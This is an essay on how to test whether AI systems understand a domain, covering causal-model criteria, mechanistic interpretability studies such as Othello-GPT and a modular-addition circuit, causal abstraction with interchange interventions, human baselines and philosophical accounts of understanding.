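Richens and Everitt conclude that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean learning a causal model of the system. By the causal-model criterion, this conclusion is too strong. Their proof uses only which action the agent takes under each shift. Anyone could write those actions in a table, and the tester would recover the same causal model from the table as from the sailor. Block's conversation machine would pass for the same reason.

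The theorem applies equally to a causal model and a table, though the two can differ greatly in size. The sailor's causal model has five numbers. A table covering every mixture of two of the 64 combinations, in one-percentage-point steps, would have about 200,000 rows, or twice as many if it also distinguished what the barometer showed.

If the causal model has a short description, so does an ideal agent's whole pattern of behaviour, because a planning program of fixed length can turn the model into the right actions. The tester's procedure, also a program of fixed length, can turn the actions back into the model. But the system under test may not use that short description, just as a table of falling distances calculated from ½gt² does not contain the formula.

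The theorem does not rule out a lookup table, but a limit on the system's size can. With 20 variables, the table would need about a trillion rows, not counting mixtures. A system that could store only a small fraction of those rows, but still chose well under shifts drawn at random from the whole set, would have to be using some regularity. Robust behaviour and small size together are much better evidence of a compact model than either alone.

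Robust behaviour does not show that the agent consults a causal model when it decides. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A sailor might use a weather model to work out the chance of a storm each morning, or she might follow a short set of rules that someone else derived from that model years ago. Her choices would be the same either way, and so would everything a tester could recover from them.

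## Looking for the causal model inside a neural network

The sailor's choices don't reveal whether she uses a causal model to make them, and a tester can't look inside her to check. But a tester who has a neural network's weights can record its internal activity, change that activity, and run the rest of the network to see what happens. Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability.

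### Reading a variable and changing it

The activity at one point in a network is a list of numbers, x. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, then sums the results and a constant, which gives w·x + b. A positive total counts as a yes. The tester finds the weights by training the probe on many examples with known answers.

Suppose a network forecasts storms from weather reports, and a linear probe can classify the pressure as low or not from the network's activity with 99% accuracy. The activity then contains information about pressure, but the network may not use it to make the forecast. A powerful probe may also compute the pressure itself from raw data preserved in the activity. A common control is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success with the real labels is weak evidence that the network itself computes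 pressure.

Probe accuracy measures association, the lowest of Pearl's three levels. To find out whether the forecast depends on the pressure signal, the tester has to intervene on it. She changes the activity so that it indicates high pressure instead of low, leaves everything else alone and runs the remaining layers. If the network uses the signal as the true causal model would, its storm forecast should drop from 0.8 to 0.1. If it relies only on the barometer reading, the forecast should stay at 0.656.

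The drop has to match the prediction, because almost any large change to a network's activity will alter its output somehow. A random change of the same size is therefore a useful comparison.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Li and colleagues. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. The version that later researchers studied most was trained on games of random legal moves, so it had to learn which moves were legal but not which were good.

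It is hard to tell from a transcript of an Othello game which moves are legal. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A black disc placed three moves ago may be white by now. Li and colleagues left a quarter of the game tree out of the training data, and the model still predicted legal moves there, so it had not just memorised games.

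Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white. Linear probes made many errors, but probes with an extra layer cut the error rate to 1.7%. To test whether the model used this information, they edited its activity so that a disc changed colour on the internal board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one.

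The failure of the linear probes left room for doubt, because a powerful probe might find a board that the network doesn't represent in any simple way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares the network, as the sceptic sees it, to a climate model that has no variable for a jet stream, although a suitable program could find jet streams in its output.

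Nanda and colleagues largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They trained linear probes to read each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and these probes were almost always right. The network had a simple code for the board, but the first probes had been trained to read each disc's colour instead. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move, and a linear probe can't compute that either-or combination from its two parts.

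The result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello. They found similar board features in all of them, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that used no labelled boards.

Beckmann and Queloz summarise a 2024 analysis by Lin and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the consistency check), which found that the network works out the board using many local rules in parallel. One rule updates particular squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Some units track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common late on, such as those at the edge. Nanda and colleagues found that the network seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves, when simpler rules may be enough.

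Othello's rule for flipping discs is short and applies to every square in every direction. A network that stores separate rules for separate squares can track the board accurately, and use that information, without a compact model of how moves change the board. The edits are good evidence that the network has an internal model that affects its output, but not that the model is compact. They are also consistent with the earlier finding that fine-tuned copies of such networks often confused boards with the same legal moves.

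### Swapping one value for another

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues adapted to neural networks, extends this kind of test from one variable, such as an edited board square, to a whole algorithm. The tester writes down a causal model of how the network might solve its task, then checks whether corresponding interventions on the model and the network have matching effects. The usual method is an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value in one run with the corresponding value from another.

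Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A tester hypothesizes that it first adds a and b to get a partial sum S, then adds c. She thinks she has found the activity that holds S.

1. Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3. The hypothesis implies that S is 3, and the network answers 6.
2. Run it on 4 + 5 + 6 and record the same activity, which should now hold 9.
3. Run it on 1 + 2 + 3 again, but replace the activity with the recorded one.

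If the network uses the partial sum, it should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. Neither original problem has that answer.

One swap isn't enough, and this one is a poor choice. A network that adds the last two numbers first would also answer 12 if the replaced activity held their sum, because 1 + 11 is 12. Using less regular numbers would distinguish the two orders of addition, just as a well-chosen intervention distinguishes rival causal models of the weather.

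| What the replaced activity holds | Answer after a swap from 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer after a swap from 4 + 7 + 20 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 28 |
| a + c | 12 | 26 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| b alone | 9 | 11 |
| c alone | 9 | 23 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The tester repeats this with many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy.

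Real networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of units. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, an alignment map. The map φ converts the network's activity h into new coordinates, a few of which are supposed to hold S. The tester swaps those coordinates and uses the inverse map, φ⁻¹, to turn the result back into activity. φ has to be reversible so that no information is lost. Geiger and colleagues developed a method that trains φ to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. They used only linear maps, which amount to viewing the activity from a different angle.

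### When the mapping does the work

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that without some such limit, the method can't distinguish one algorithm from another. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer's activity is different for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost;
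- every layer has some pattern of activity that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map matches the network perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task, for every interchange intervention.

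The addition example shows roughly why. A network could memorise a separate answer for each set of three numbers and never compute a partial sum. Its activity would still identify the three numbers, so a sufficiently complex map could read them, calculate a + b and put the result in a coordinate labelled S. After a swap, the inverse map could calculate that the answer should be 14 and produce a pattern of activity that makes the network output 14. The network would pass the test even though only the map had computed the partial sum. Block similarly attributed the intelligence of his conversation machine to its programmers.

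The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. They tested for an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. They used four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and only the two larger ones had learned the task. With a complex non-linear map, all four sizes matched the algorithm perfectly even before training, when their weights were random. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

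In practice, the maps did not always work. In another experiment, on a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that copies the first input and then computes the answer in one step. Accuracy stayed near chance (50%) with every kind of map, which they attribute to a map that was too small.

### Keeping the mapping simple

The compactness condition has to cover the map between the algorithm and the network as well as the algorithm itself. Otherwise, with a complex enough map, a tester can find even a short algorithm such as "add a and b, then add c" in a network that only memorised answers. In terms of description length, she should count the bits needed for the algorithm, the map and the correction of any mismatches. If the total is at least as long as a list of the network's responses, she has not found a compact model in the network.

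A linear map that rotates the activity of 16 units has 120 free parameters, which take 1,920 bits to describe at 16 bits each. If a task has two possible answers, each swap gives at most one bit of information. By this rough calculation, the map would have to predict at least 1,920 swaps correctly to make up for the bits used to describe it. A computer can easily run that many swaps, but a non-linear map with a hundred times as many parameters would need a hundred times as many.

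The simplest reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence supports this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Small networks trained to repeat sequences do represent variables this way, however, so a test restricted to linear maps may miss variables that are there. Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the linear maps they often use to relate brain activity to computational models. Some think these maps allow too much, and others think they may be too restrictive.

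Another reply is to report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest Pythia model throughout training, the most complex map always matched the algorithm almost perfectly, while the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task. The linear result therefore seems more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

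A tester can also try the map on new inputs. The non-linear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used none of the names it was trained on, apparently because it had learned about particular names instead of the algorithm. A tester can combine this check with the comparison to an untrained network. If a map works equally well on a network with random weights, its success is not evidence of what the network learned in training.

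None of these replies sets a limit on how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, so anyone who claims to have found an algorithm inside a network should say what kind of map they allowed and how it did on both checks.

### A circuit for clock arithmetic

The clearest example of a compact rule inside a network comes from another experiment by Nanda and colleagues in 2023, which Beckmann and Queloz describe in detail. A small transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113, meaning that the count returns to 0 after 112, as on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13.

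There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and a table of the answers would take about 87,000 bits. At first the network seemed to be memorising such a table, because it soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed change from memorising to generalising "grokking".

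The researchers worked out the rule from the network's weights and tested it with interventions. The network treats each number as an angle on a circle of 113 steps. It combines the two angles using the standard formula

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for sines. Going once around the circle returns to the same place, so the network never has to subtract 113. It then scores every possible answer c by how well it matches the combined angle:

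score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over five values of k. Each k is a circle on which the numbers go round k times as fast. The right answer scores 1 on every circle.

The network needs several circles because a single circle gives nearly the same score to neighbouring answers. The effect of combining circles is visible even with two, here k = 1 and k = 40, chosen for illustration.

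| Candidate answer to 55 + 71 | k = 1 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.994 | 1.58 |

It is hard to tell 13 from 14 on the slow circle, or 13 from 30 on the fast one. Together the two circles clearly favour 13, and three more widen the margin.

The change from table to rule depended on weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that discourages storing each answer separately. To follow the change, the researchers switched off either the circuit or the rest of the network at various points in training and measured how well the remaining part did. They found that the network first memorised answers, then formed the circuit alongside them, and that weight decay then gradually removed the memorised answers.

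Accuracy on new sums reached its maximum only in that last stage. So for a while the network contained a general rule but still failed the test, because the memorised answers interfered. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the network had just memorised a table of answers.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use the circuit as their main example of principled understanding, the highest of the three tiers of understanding they propose for language models. Each tier corresponds to something researchers can look for inside a network.

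- Conceptual understanding: the network has an internal feature that responds to one thing in all its descriptions. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text in several languages and to pictures. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding: the network connects its features to represent facts and, in some cases, keeps them up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
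- Principled understanding: the network has a compact circuit that generates the facts, so it no longer needs to store them one by one.

In the weather example, a feature for air pressure would be in the lowest tier, and a record of today's pressure would be in the middle tier. A circuit that computes both the barometer reading and the chance of a storm from the pressure would be in the highest tier.

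Principled understanding is close to the causal-model criterion, but it is defined by one principle unifying many facts and does not require causes. Modular addition has no causes, so the circuit that computes it is strong evidence that a network can find a compact rule on its own, but it provides no evidence that a network can distinguish causes from correlations.

Beckmann and Queloz also warn that large language models seldom rely on a single circuit, calling them a "motley mix" of mechanisms. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the answer at around 92 while others compute its last digit, and together they produce 95. Unreliable mechanisms can also prevail over reliable ones. In one case, researchers found a circuit that correctly detects whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms, which respond to whether its content is plausible, often override it.

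This makes it harder to draw conclusions about the whole model from one circuit. A tester who finds a good circuit still has to measure how often it determines the answer. She can switch it off and count how many answers change, then switch off competing circuits, as the researchers did with modular addition.

### When the activity is right and the answer is wrong

A written test could miss a causal model if other mechanisms kept the causal model from affecting the answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) claim to have found something like this in language models. They tested nine open models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 80 CLadder questions whose stated facts contradict common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer.

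The models' yes/no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time, so none did clearly better than guessing. But a linear probe of the same models' activity could recover the answer that the stated facts supported with 97% to 100% accuracy. Ding and Zhang trained the probe only on questions that agree with common sense. The gap of about 50 percentage points between the probe's accuracy and the models' accuracy hardly changed with model size.

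They ruled out several simple explanations:

- 47.5% of the right answers were yes, so a habit of always saying yes or no can't explain the low scores.
- At two layers fixed in advance, the probe was still at least 91.9% accurate, so the result didn't depend on picking the best layer.
- A probe trained on random labels averaged between 64% and 69%, about 30 points or more below the real one.
- Two models that had not been trained to follow instructions showed the same gap, so that training doesn't explain it.

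A more serious problem, which Ding and Zhang acknowledge, is that what the probe learned was partly tied to the format of the question, so it may have detected the format as well as the causal direction. They therefore base their claim on a more tightly controlled set of questions, which separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's own answers were both right every time on these questions. The best-controlled evidence that the activity encodes causal direction thus comes from a test that showed no gap between the probe's accuracy and that model's. Mistral-7B did show a gap when the wording was terse. It called every correlation a cause, while the probe still gave the right answers.

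The interventions are also less conclusive than the probe scores suggest. Ding and Zhang removed the main direction in Qwen2.5-7B's activity that distinguished a causal question from its reversed version. This erased 96% of the difference between the model's responses to the two versions, while removing a random direction erased almost none. But they did this on 30 pairs of commonsense questions, where the model's knowledge and the stated facts agree. When they adjusted the same direction on the questions that defy common sense, accuracy rose only from 50% to 51.2%.

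In a further test, they took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced all of its final activity with the activity from a similar commonsense question it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers, compared with 13 when the replacement came from a random question. But they made the swap after the network's last block, where only the output layer remains. Activity copied at that point includes the other question's answer, so the result can't show that the model held the right answer to the original question. A swap in an earlier layer, limited to the causal direction, would be a better test.

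Some of the strongest evidence for the claim is behavioural. When Ding and Zhang asked Qwen2.5-7B to choose between two arrows, one from cause to effect and one the other way, it was right on nearly all the questions that defy common sense. It was right on only 26% when asked an ordinary yes/no question about the cause. The correct arrow appears to have always been option A, so a preference for A would have raised the score. But the model didn't simply choose A every time, because it scored below 40% when the options were "Yes" and "No" versions of the causal claim and A was again correct.

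CLadder questions state the causal graph, so choosing the right arrow may require little more than keeping track of that information. A correct choice would show only that the network retained a causal model it was given. The problem may also be limited to older or smaller models, since GPT-5.5 did well on such questions in the CLadder audit.

A failed written test therefore shows only that the model didn't give the right answers to questions in that form. Before concluding that the model lacks the causal information, a tester should ask for the same information in another form, such as a choice of arrows or a probability. This takes far less work than looking inside the model, and it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. If every form fails and the weights are available, a probe may still find the information, but it can also miss it. On one of Ding and Zhang's controlled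 sets, a probe that had not been trained on similar questions was right only 8% of the time, although the model answered every question correctly.

If a network's internal activity did contain a causal model that its answers failed to reflect, the network would still not meet the causal-model criterion for understanding, which also requires right answers. But the failure would be easier to fix, because the network might need only a different question or some training in how to answer.

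## Deciding how much is enough for understanding

No system gives the right answer after every change to a domain. A tester with scores, and perhaps findings from inside the network, still has to decide which changes should count and how many right answers are enough. One way to set the standard is to ask ordinary adults the same questions, since they presumably understand soup, stoves and spilled water.

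### How well people do

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios about everyday actions. Each scenario had a blank and two possible completions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one, a pot of soup is on the stove, Ali turns the stove on, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder.

People were right 71% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. The small open model gemma-4-12b scored only 61%, but its answers matched people's more closely than any other model's did.

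People and models also tended to make mistakes in the same cases. Both did well when the soup was on the stove, but badly when a one-word change put it on the table and made "colder" the right answer. Another experiment changed only details that should not matter. When asked what happens to coffee on the table when Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people said it gets colder, but fewer than 1% said the same about stew.

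Carelessness doesn't explain most of this. In a second group, people tended to repeat their errors when they saw a question again, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

The questions themselves may explain some of the errors. In one sample item, Mark starts north of Milwaukee and goes west, which puts him to the northwest, but the options are northeast and southeast. The stew result may also reflect a sensible assumption that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, since nothing else explains why the story mentions it. Adding "the stew stays on the table" to the story would show how many of the errors come from that assumption.

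### Pattern matching or hidden competence

To find out why gemma-4-12b's answers resembled people's, Studdiford and Lupyan studied its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. For each problem, they wrote three edits that changed the right answer, such as putting a painting south of Ali instead of north, and three that did not, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. They copied each head's activity from an edited problem into a run on the original and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. This sorted the heads into those that responded more to the content and those that responded more to the abstract relation.

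Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly weakened the match between the model's answers and people's. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than switching off random heads. The pattern held across the 15 best models in the analysis.

Studdiford and Lupyan favour the interpretation that people match patterns too, because people's errors are consistent and a model that relies on content predicts them well. They argue that content usually helps with everyday problems, which leave many details unstated.

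The other reading is that people and language models both have an abstract causal model but often fail to use it. The abstraction-sensitive heads show that the language models encode some of its structure, and Studdiford and Lupyan accept that someone who gets the painting question wrong can see the mistake on reflection.

The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because two systems can make the same errors for different reasons, and it switched off components only in models, not in people. Removing the content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy more than removing the others did, so damage to the models may explain some of the lost resemblance. The experiment didn't look inside DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which made fewer of the human errors. A simple further test would ask people where the soup is before asking what happens to it. If the errors disappear, people had the right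 model and did not apply it.

A standard that requires the same answer regardless of irrelevant details would fail most people on the stew question. A tester who thinks those people understand heat has to accept a lower standard or give credit for what they would say on reflection. The tester should then make the same allowance for a language model, for example by giving it time to reason or a second look at the question.

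### Choosing a human baseline

The choice of people for comparison also matters. The AutumnBench researchers compared their models with the 80th percentile of human players, while the 71% figure is an average. Chen and colleagues cite Cameron Buckner's complaint that researchers often compare AI systems with an idealised human, a habit he calls "anthropofabulation". Reporting the spread of human scores avoids this problem because readers can see whether a model falls below most people or only below the best.

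A human baseline can show whether a failing is unique to machines, but it should not be used as the passing score. A system that advises people about gas leaks should score above 71% even if its users do not.

Asking people how well they understand something is no substitute for testing them. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". They had people rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out how some of them worked, and rate themselves again. People's ratings fell after they tried to explain. Many people also wrongly think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedalling drives a bicycle, two more of Keil's examples given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

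A what-if question can expose the same gap. If a bicycle's chain also ran around the front wheel, the rider could hardly steer, because the chain would hold the wheel in line. Someone who feels sure she understands bicycles but can't work this out has a less complete model than she thinks. A language model's statement that it understands bicycles is no better evidence of understanding than her confidence.

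### What right answers may leave out

Some philosophers object that a system could answer what-if questions correctly and still not understand. Siegel's *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* uses an example from David Lewis. Lewis writes a reference for X, who gets a job at Cornell because of it, meets a partner there and eventually has grandchildren. On Woodward's account, "Lewis's letter caused X's grandchildren to exist" is an explanation, because the grandchildren would not exist without the letter. But this explanation gives very little understanding to someone who knows nothing else.

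Siegel compares two ways of adding to it. One describes the job, the partner and the children. The other describes why Lewis wrote the letter, how the post delivered it and who on the hiring committee admired him. He argues that both versions let someone answer the same number of what-if questions, but that only the first gives understanding. He concludes that understanding also requires a particular mental state, in which a person sees how each cause contributes to the outcome, as the reader of a story does.

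But the two versions answer different questions. A reader can use the first to work out what would have happened if X had taken the job and never met the partner, and the second to work out what would have happened if a thief had stolen the letter. Someone who wonders how a letter led to grandchildren needs the first kind of answer. Siegel also offers a version that lists the later events without connecting them: X met Y in 1991, and A and B were born. This version fails too, because it leaves out whose children A and B are, so nobody could infer from it whether they would have existed without Y.

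Testing a claim to understand how one thing leads to another therefore requires questions about the steps in between. A count of right answers may not show whether the test included them. If a system could answer all of those questions but still lacked the mental state Siegel describes, its answers would not show that it was missing. Siegel treats this state as basic and does not define it in other terms.

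Another objection is that the model must have the right causal history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex. Another patient, Alex B., is so similar that talking to her would have left the system in exactly the same state. If the system understands Alex but not Alex B., whom it has never met, only its history can account for the difference.

History seems to settle which Alex the model is about, but it doesn't affect how well the model would predict either one. The causal-model criterion concerns the model's quality, and the tester separately specifies which Alex she means when she states the claim. History still matters as evidence because it may reveal contamination.

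The remaining objection on this side is that understanding may require experience. Chen and colleagues mention a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is. They also suggest that experience may be needed only to acquire the right model, in which case the model would be the understanding. The issue hardly arises for barometers. For grief, a careful tester would claim only that a system correctly predicts how a bereaved person's behaviour would change under stated conditions, and would leave open whether it knows what grief is like.

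### Hearing the cause from someone else

The opposite objection is that the criterion demands too much. People often seem to understand why something happened as soon as someone tells them the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over such cases. Bradford Skow says that a person can know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid without understanding why it did. Stephen Grimm replies that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. He thinks a cook who knows that she is chopping onions understands why her eyes are watering, even if she knows nothing about the chemistry. Paulina Sliwa thinks such cases involve some understanding, though perhaps not much.

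Alison Hills requires more. She holds that a person who understands why something happened can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and infer the effect from the cause and the cause from the effect, both in that case and in similar ones. Critics reply that merely knowing a cause already takes abilities like these. Xingming Hu gives the example of a child who says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it but has no idea what would have happened if she hadn't. Hu concludes that the child does not even know the cause.

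Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, accepts the example but draws a different lesson. The child can't answer because she lacks the concept of a cause. Anyone who has that concept and hears that A caused B can work out that B wouldn't have happened without A. Other what-if questions require more than that. The first two rows of the table use Morita's examples, and the third applies his distinction to the barometer.

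| What someone has heard | Question that the concept of a cause is enough to answer | Question that takes more |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-volt batteries in a cardboard box started a fire | What if the box had held no batteries? | What if they had been AA batteries? |
| The Earth's rotation makes northern typhoons turn anticlockwise | What if the Earth turned the other way? | Which way does bathwater turn as it drains? |
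| Air pressure moves the barometer's needle and brings storms | What if someone pushed the needle down? | What if someone sealed the barometer in an airtight jar? |

The AA batteries would probably not have started a fire, because their terminals are at opposite ends and a stray piece of metal is less likely to connect them. Bathwater can turn either way, because the Earth's rotation has too little effect at that scale to matter. In a rigid airtight jar, the needle would stop following the weather, but storms would still come.

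Morita concludes that understanding why is more than knowing the cause, though he grants that the two are often interchangeable at a low level and that the line between them is hard to draw. A tester doesn't need to draw it, because someone who has only heard the cause still meets the criterion to a low degree. That person has a causal model with a single arrow and can use it to answer a few what-if questions.

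The table is more useful for choosing questions. CLadder's items include the causal graph, and with the graph given, asking about the needle tests little beyond the concept of a cause. Asking about the airtight jar is a better test of whether a system understands barometers, because the graph alone doesn't supply the answer.

### Models known to be false

Science relies on models known to be false, such as frictionless planes. If understanding requires a true model, physics students who learn from frictionless planes don't understand sliding blocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main responses. Catherine Elgin holds that understanding need not be true in every respect. She compares an idealised law to a paint sample that differs slightly from the shade on the wall but still shows a customer what that shade looks like. Michael Strevens holds that an idealisation helps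 by drawing attention to what makes a difference. The ideal gas law sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero because they hardly affect the behaviour it explains.

The causal-model criterion can be applied to such models case by case. A block on a frictionless slope at angle θ accelerates at g sin θ. If the coefficient of friction is μ, a block sliding down the slope accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ). The table compares the acceleration in the frictionless model, in metres per second squared, with that on an icy slope (μ = 0.02) and a rough one (μ = 0.4).

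| Change | Frictionless model | Icy slope | Rough slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (slope at 30°) | 4.9 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Double the block's mass | 4.9 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Lower the slope to 20° | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0 (the block stays put) |

On the icy slope, the false model predicts the effects of both changes almost correctly. On the rough slope, it is still right that mass makes no difference but badly wrong about the angle. A system that had only this model would understand how blocks slide on ice and one fact about blocks on rough wood. It would understand nothing about the effect of oiling the wood, because the model has no variable for friction.

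The frictionless slope is an acceptable simplification because, on ice, it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the angle, which is the variable it uses. The barometer rule is also a simplification that works within limits, but it is rejected because it is wrong about what happens when someone moves the needle, its only variable.

A compact model that is partly wrong about its domain can therefore count as understanding of the changes that its errors don't affect. A system understands more if it can also identify where the model stops working, and reports this when asked about rough wood, than if it applies the formula everywhere.

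### Domains without causes

Mathematics has no causes, so nobody can intervene on it in the usual sense. One solution is to replace causes with the broader idea of dependence. On Finnur Dellsén's dependency modelling account, a person understands something to the extent that she has an accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who take this approach usually treat causation as one kind of dependence.

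A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. This rule works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. For example, 261 is 2 × 100 + 6 × 10 + 1, so it leaves the same remainder as 2 + 6 + 1 = 9.

A tester can change the base in which people write numbers, since she can't change the remainder that 10 leaves. In base 8 the places are worth 1, 8, 64 and so on. Dividing 8 by 3 leaves 2, so the rule fails for 3, but dividing 8 by 7 leaves 1, so it works for 7. For example, 21 is written as 25 in base 8. Its digits add up to 7, which shows that it is divisible by 7, but someone who applied the memorised rule would wrongly conclude that it is not divisible by 3. A person who knows what the rule depends on can also predict that in base 16 it will work for 3, 5 and 15.

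Changing the base is somewhat like pushing the needle, since the digit sum is a sign of divisibility just as the needle is a sign of storms. Writing twenty-one in base 8 instead of base 10 changes its digit sum from 3 to 7, but it is still divisible by 3.

The direction of dependence is harder to establish in mathematics. Two theorems may each follow from the other, and no experiment can show which depends on which. The answer may vary with the axioms or definitions a textbook starts from, so a tester should state them and ask what would follow from changing one. The change should leave a coherent problem, unlike "What if 7 were even?", which has no settled answer to grade responses against.

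### Wording the verdict

All these cases suggest that understanding comes in degrees. Hubert and Malfatti (2023) say in *Towards Ideal Understanding* that this is compatible with a minimum threshold, below which someone doesn't understand at all. They say the threshold depends on who the person is and what they are trying to do, so it is different for a child and a Nobel prize winner.

Philosophers have set the minimum and maximum for understanding far apart. Hubert and Malfatti report that Kareem Khalifa's minimum is believing one approximately true explanation. Christoph Kelp's maximum is knowing everything about a phenomenon and how it all connects. A physicist who can explain a cannonball's fall by both gravity and the conservation of energy still falls short of Kelp's maximum if she doesn't see that the two explanations are related.

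Freeborn uses planetary orbits to illustrate the steps in between. Tycho Brahe could predict positions by interpolating from accurate tables. Kepler derived the positions from ellipses, Newton derived the ellipses from an inverse-square force, and Gauss related that force to a field that spreads evenly from a point in three dimensions. Freeborn credits Brahe with a little understanding. Brahe would get less credit under the causal-model criterion, because he couldn't use a table of positions to work out what would happen if something knocked a planet off course.

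Systems can't always be ranked this neatly. LOOK-UP predicts falls better than EQUATION in an ordinary room but worse in a vacuum. We can say without qualification that one system gives more right answers than another only if it is right in every case where the other is, and in some further cases too. Otherwise the ranking depends on which changes matter, and a verdict has no definite meaning unless it names them.

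The five-step procedure specifies the system and the target. The verdict should also state the range of changes, the conditions under which the system answered, a human comparison if there is one, and anything known about the internal model. A verdict on gemma-4-12b might read: "When it chooses between two answers without reasoning at length, this model usually predicts what everyday actions do to objects, but it is unreliable when an action doesn't change the object. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people recruited online. Irrelevant details often change its answers, and the parts of the network that respond to such details strongly affect those answers."

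When a manager or regulator needs a yes-or-no verdict, the tester should set the threshold before seeing the scores, based on the changes the system is likely to encounter in its intended use and the harm a wrong answer could do. The verdict will be about whether the system is fit for that use, and the same scores could justify a different verdict for another use.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn offers a graded verdict on deep learning as a whole. He says that a system understands a property of a target if it has an adequate internal model that tracks the property without memorising it, if stable principles connect the model's terms to the target's, and if the system can use the model to derive the property. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep learning systems often meet these conditions but fall short of scientific understanding in three ways:

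- their internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the domain;
- they don't explicitly derive what they know from more basic principles;
- their competence is spread over fragments that work locally, with few general principles to connect them.

Freeborn takes his cases from geometry, algebra and the dynamics of games, where it is fairly clear what the system should have learned. In the geometrical case, the network approximated a landscape with many flat pieces. Each piece is accurate locally, but none corresponds to a term in the formula for the peak or the crater. He also cites an experiment in which Gary Marcus used only even numbers to train a small network to output whatever number it received. The network worked for other even numbers close to those in its training but gave nonsense for odd ones.

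Networks that other researchers have analyzed give the hypothesis mixed support. Othello-GPT fits it well, since it tracks the board with many local rules. The clock-arithmetic network fits only partly. It uses angles and cosines instead of the variables a textbook on remainders would use, but its competence is not fragmented, because one short rule covers every sum.

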